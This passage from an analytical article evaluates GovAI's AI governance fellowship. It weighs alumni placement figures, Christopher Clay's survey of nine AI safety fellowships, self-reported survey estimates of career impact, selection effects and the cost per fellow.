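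GovAI said in its 2025 report that about 60% of alumni were in a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. Someone writing a doctorate on AI regulation or testing models for dangerous behaviour could therefore be doing what GovAI hoped for without being counted in the 60%. GovAI did not say how many alumni were in each group.

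GovAI did not publish a sample size either, but its yearly totals suggest a maximum of 84, the number of fellows it has reported for 2019 to 2024. The 81 fellows of 2025 are excluded because none had been out of the programme for a year when GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026. If the figure covers all 84, about 50 people had found a longer-term role. Cohorts were much smaller then, and GovAI now has to help about 100 fellows a year find their next position. The share could fall if vacancies grow more slowly than the programme, or rise if the stricter selection brings in people whom employers already want.

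GovAI has described Lennart Heim's career more fully than any other former fellow's. It wrote that he joined as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and was a leading figure in the field within two years. He later co-wrote a major report on using computing power to influence AI policy, and was also one of Bernardi's co-authors. GovAI called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training work, so his career is better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens. He also spent at least a year at GovAI after the fellowship, which may have contributed more than the three-month fellowship itself.

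The winter fellow who studied Chinese media went on to another fellowship, at IAPS. This is fairly common. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, posted on the EA Forum, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done any of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Of the 118 from GovAI, 12 (10.2%) had later done another fellowship. The average across the nine programmes was 11.1%. The figure was 6.9% for MATS, a mainly technical programme, and 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship that shares many alumni with GovAI.

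Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to a second fellowship at a similar level. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship provides money and mentoring during a career change, and that some people need six months of that instead of three. This seems right for someone changing both country and profession. It would be more worrying if fellows were taking second fellowships because there were no jobs, but the profiles alone don't show why they took them.

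Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni across the nine programmes were still working in AI safety. This is compatible with GovAI's 60%, which covers a single programme and counts only longer-term roles in governance. Clay's estimate is also rougher. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and told a commenter that he had used no formal definition of working in AI safety. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which would inflate the estimate.

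In a recent job advertisement, GovAI said that alumni of its programmes had founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests and training environments for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum. It did not specify which programme the founders had attended. They probably developed both organisations as Research Scholars, a one-year position, because GovAI's descriptions of what Research Scholars have done include founding organisations that closely match these two. Neither is therefore good evidence of what the three-month fellowship leads to.

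### The 2024 alumni survey

GovAI ran its first comprehensive alumni survey in 2024. According to GovAI, the vast majority of respondents said the fellowship had sped up their careers and significantly increased their future impact in the field. The average respondent estimated that it had saved them one year and raised their impact by 50%.

GovAI did not publish the number of respondents or the response rate. Its own totals imply that it could have surveyed at most about 84 people, and those who had stayed in the field and were grateful for the help were probably more likely to reply. In a group this small, one or two high estimates can also raise the average considerably. If nine people estimated a 20% increase in impact and a tenth estimated 320%, the average would be 50%. The median would be less affected by such outliers, but GovAI did not publish it.

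The one-year estimate is easier to interpret than the 50% estimate. Respondents can compare themselves with colleagues who entered the field by another route, and they know roughly which jobs they could have got before the fellowship. Few people could reliably estimate a change in impact, because they would have to put a number on the value of their future work and then imagine a career in which they never came to GovAI.

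The two estimates also describe different benefits. Being a year ahead adds about 3% to a thirty-year career, so most of the 50% has to come from other benefits, such as better jobs, better judgement or more useful contacts. Respondents who expect the most important decisions about AI to be made in the next few years might value the extra year much more.

The best-supported explanation is contacts, which alumni credited in the same survey. GovAI says participants in earlier surveys also named useful connections and subject knowledge as the main benefits. People can report on the role of contacts more reliably than on their total impact, because they usually remember who told them about a vacancy or recommended them for it.

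### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

Since GovAI selects for ability and commitment, many of its fellows would probably have found work in the field without the fellowship. A 60% placement rate therefore doesn't show whether the programme changed many careers or hardly any.

The difference matters for judging the programme's value. If each of the 81 fellows of 2025 received about £11,000, the stipends totalled roughly £0.9 million. If the fellowship made a decisive difference to half of them, the stipends cost about £22,000 for each fellow in that half. If it did so for only one in ten, the figure rises to about £110,000. Neither figure includes staff or offices. A grantmaker who commented on Clay's analysis called fellowship programmes puzzling to evaluate, and Clay left this question open and asked for help with it.

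GovAI could get a better answer by following the applicants who reached the final stage and narrowly missed a place. They resemble the fellows in ability and motivation, and GovAI already has their applications and test results. If 60% of fellows and 45% of these applicants were working in AI governance a year later, the fellowship might account for the 15-percentage-point difference. But with only 80 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so GovAI would have to combine several years. Some rejected applicants also join other fellowships. The comparison would then measure how much better GovAI's fellowship is than the alternatives, which is useful to GovAI's donors but is weaker evidence of the value of fellowships in general.

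The fellowship could clearly benefit fellows and still benefit the field less. Suppose a fellow hears about a job through GovAI and gets it ahead of an equally good candidate. The fellow's career has improved, but the employer is no better off. GovAI argues that institutions cannot find enough qualified people, which would make such cases rare. If it is wrong about the shortage, some of the value that alumni see in their contacts comes from getting jobs that other candidates would have filled equally well.

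People also disagree about which jobs count as a success. GovAI lists posts at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among its alumni's influential roles, and a governance specialist there may well be able to improve the company's safety policies. One commenter on Clay's analysis regarded these companies as the source of the risks and wanted to know how many alumni worked on making their models more capable. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of alumni across the nine programmes, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He gave no separate figure for GovAI, whose fellows are more likely than those of technical programmes to do policy work.

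GovAI has since built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programmes, which it plans to use to improve outreach, selection and career support. The database could show whether the 60% holds for the larger cohorts, whether people stay in the field after the first year, and whether applicants who did well on the work test also did well later. To estimate the fellowship's effect, GovAI would also have to include people it turned down, but it has described the database as covering only alumni.

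GovAI is also investing in the network that alumni say helped them. It held its first alumni reunion in 2025, invited alumni to the opening of its London office that June, and planned more reunions for 2026. It also sought a head of community and partnerships, whose work would include keeping in touch with former fellows. In 2026 it advertised for a programme manager who might expand its job referral system and build career support that continues after the fellowship.
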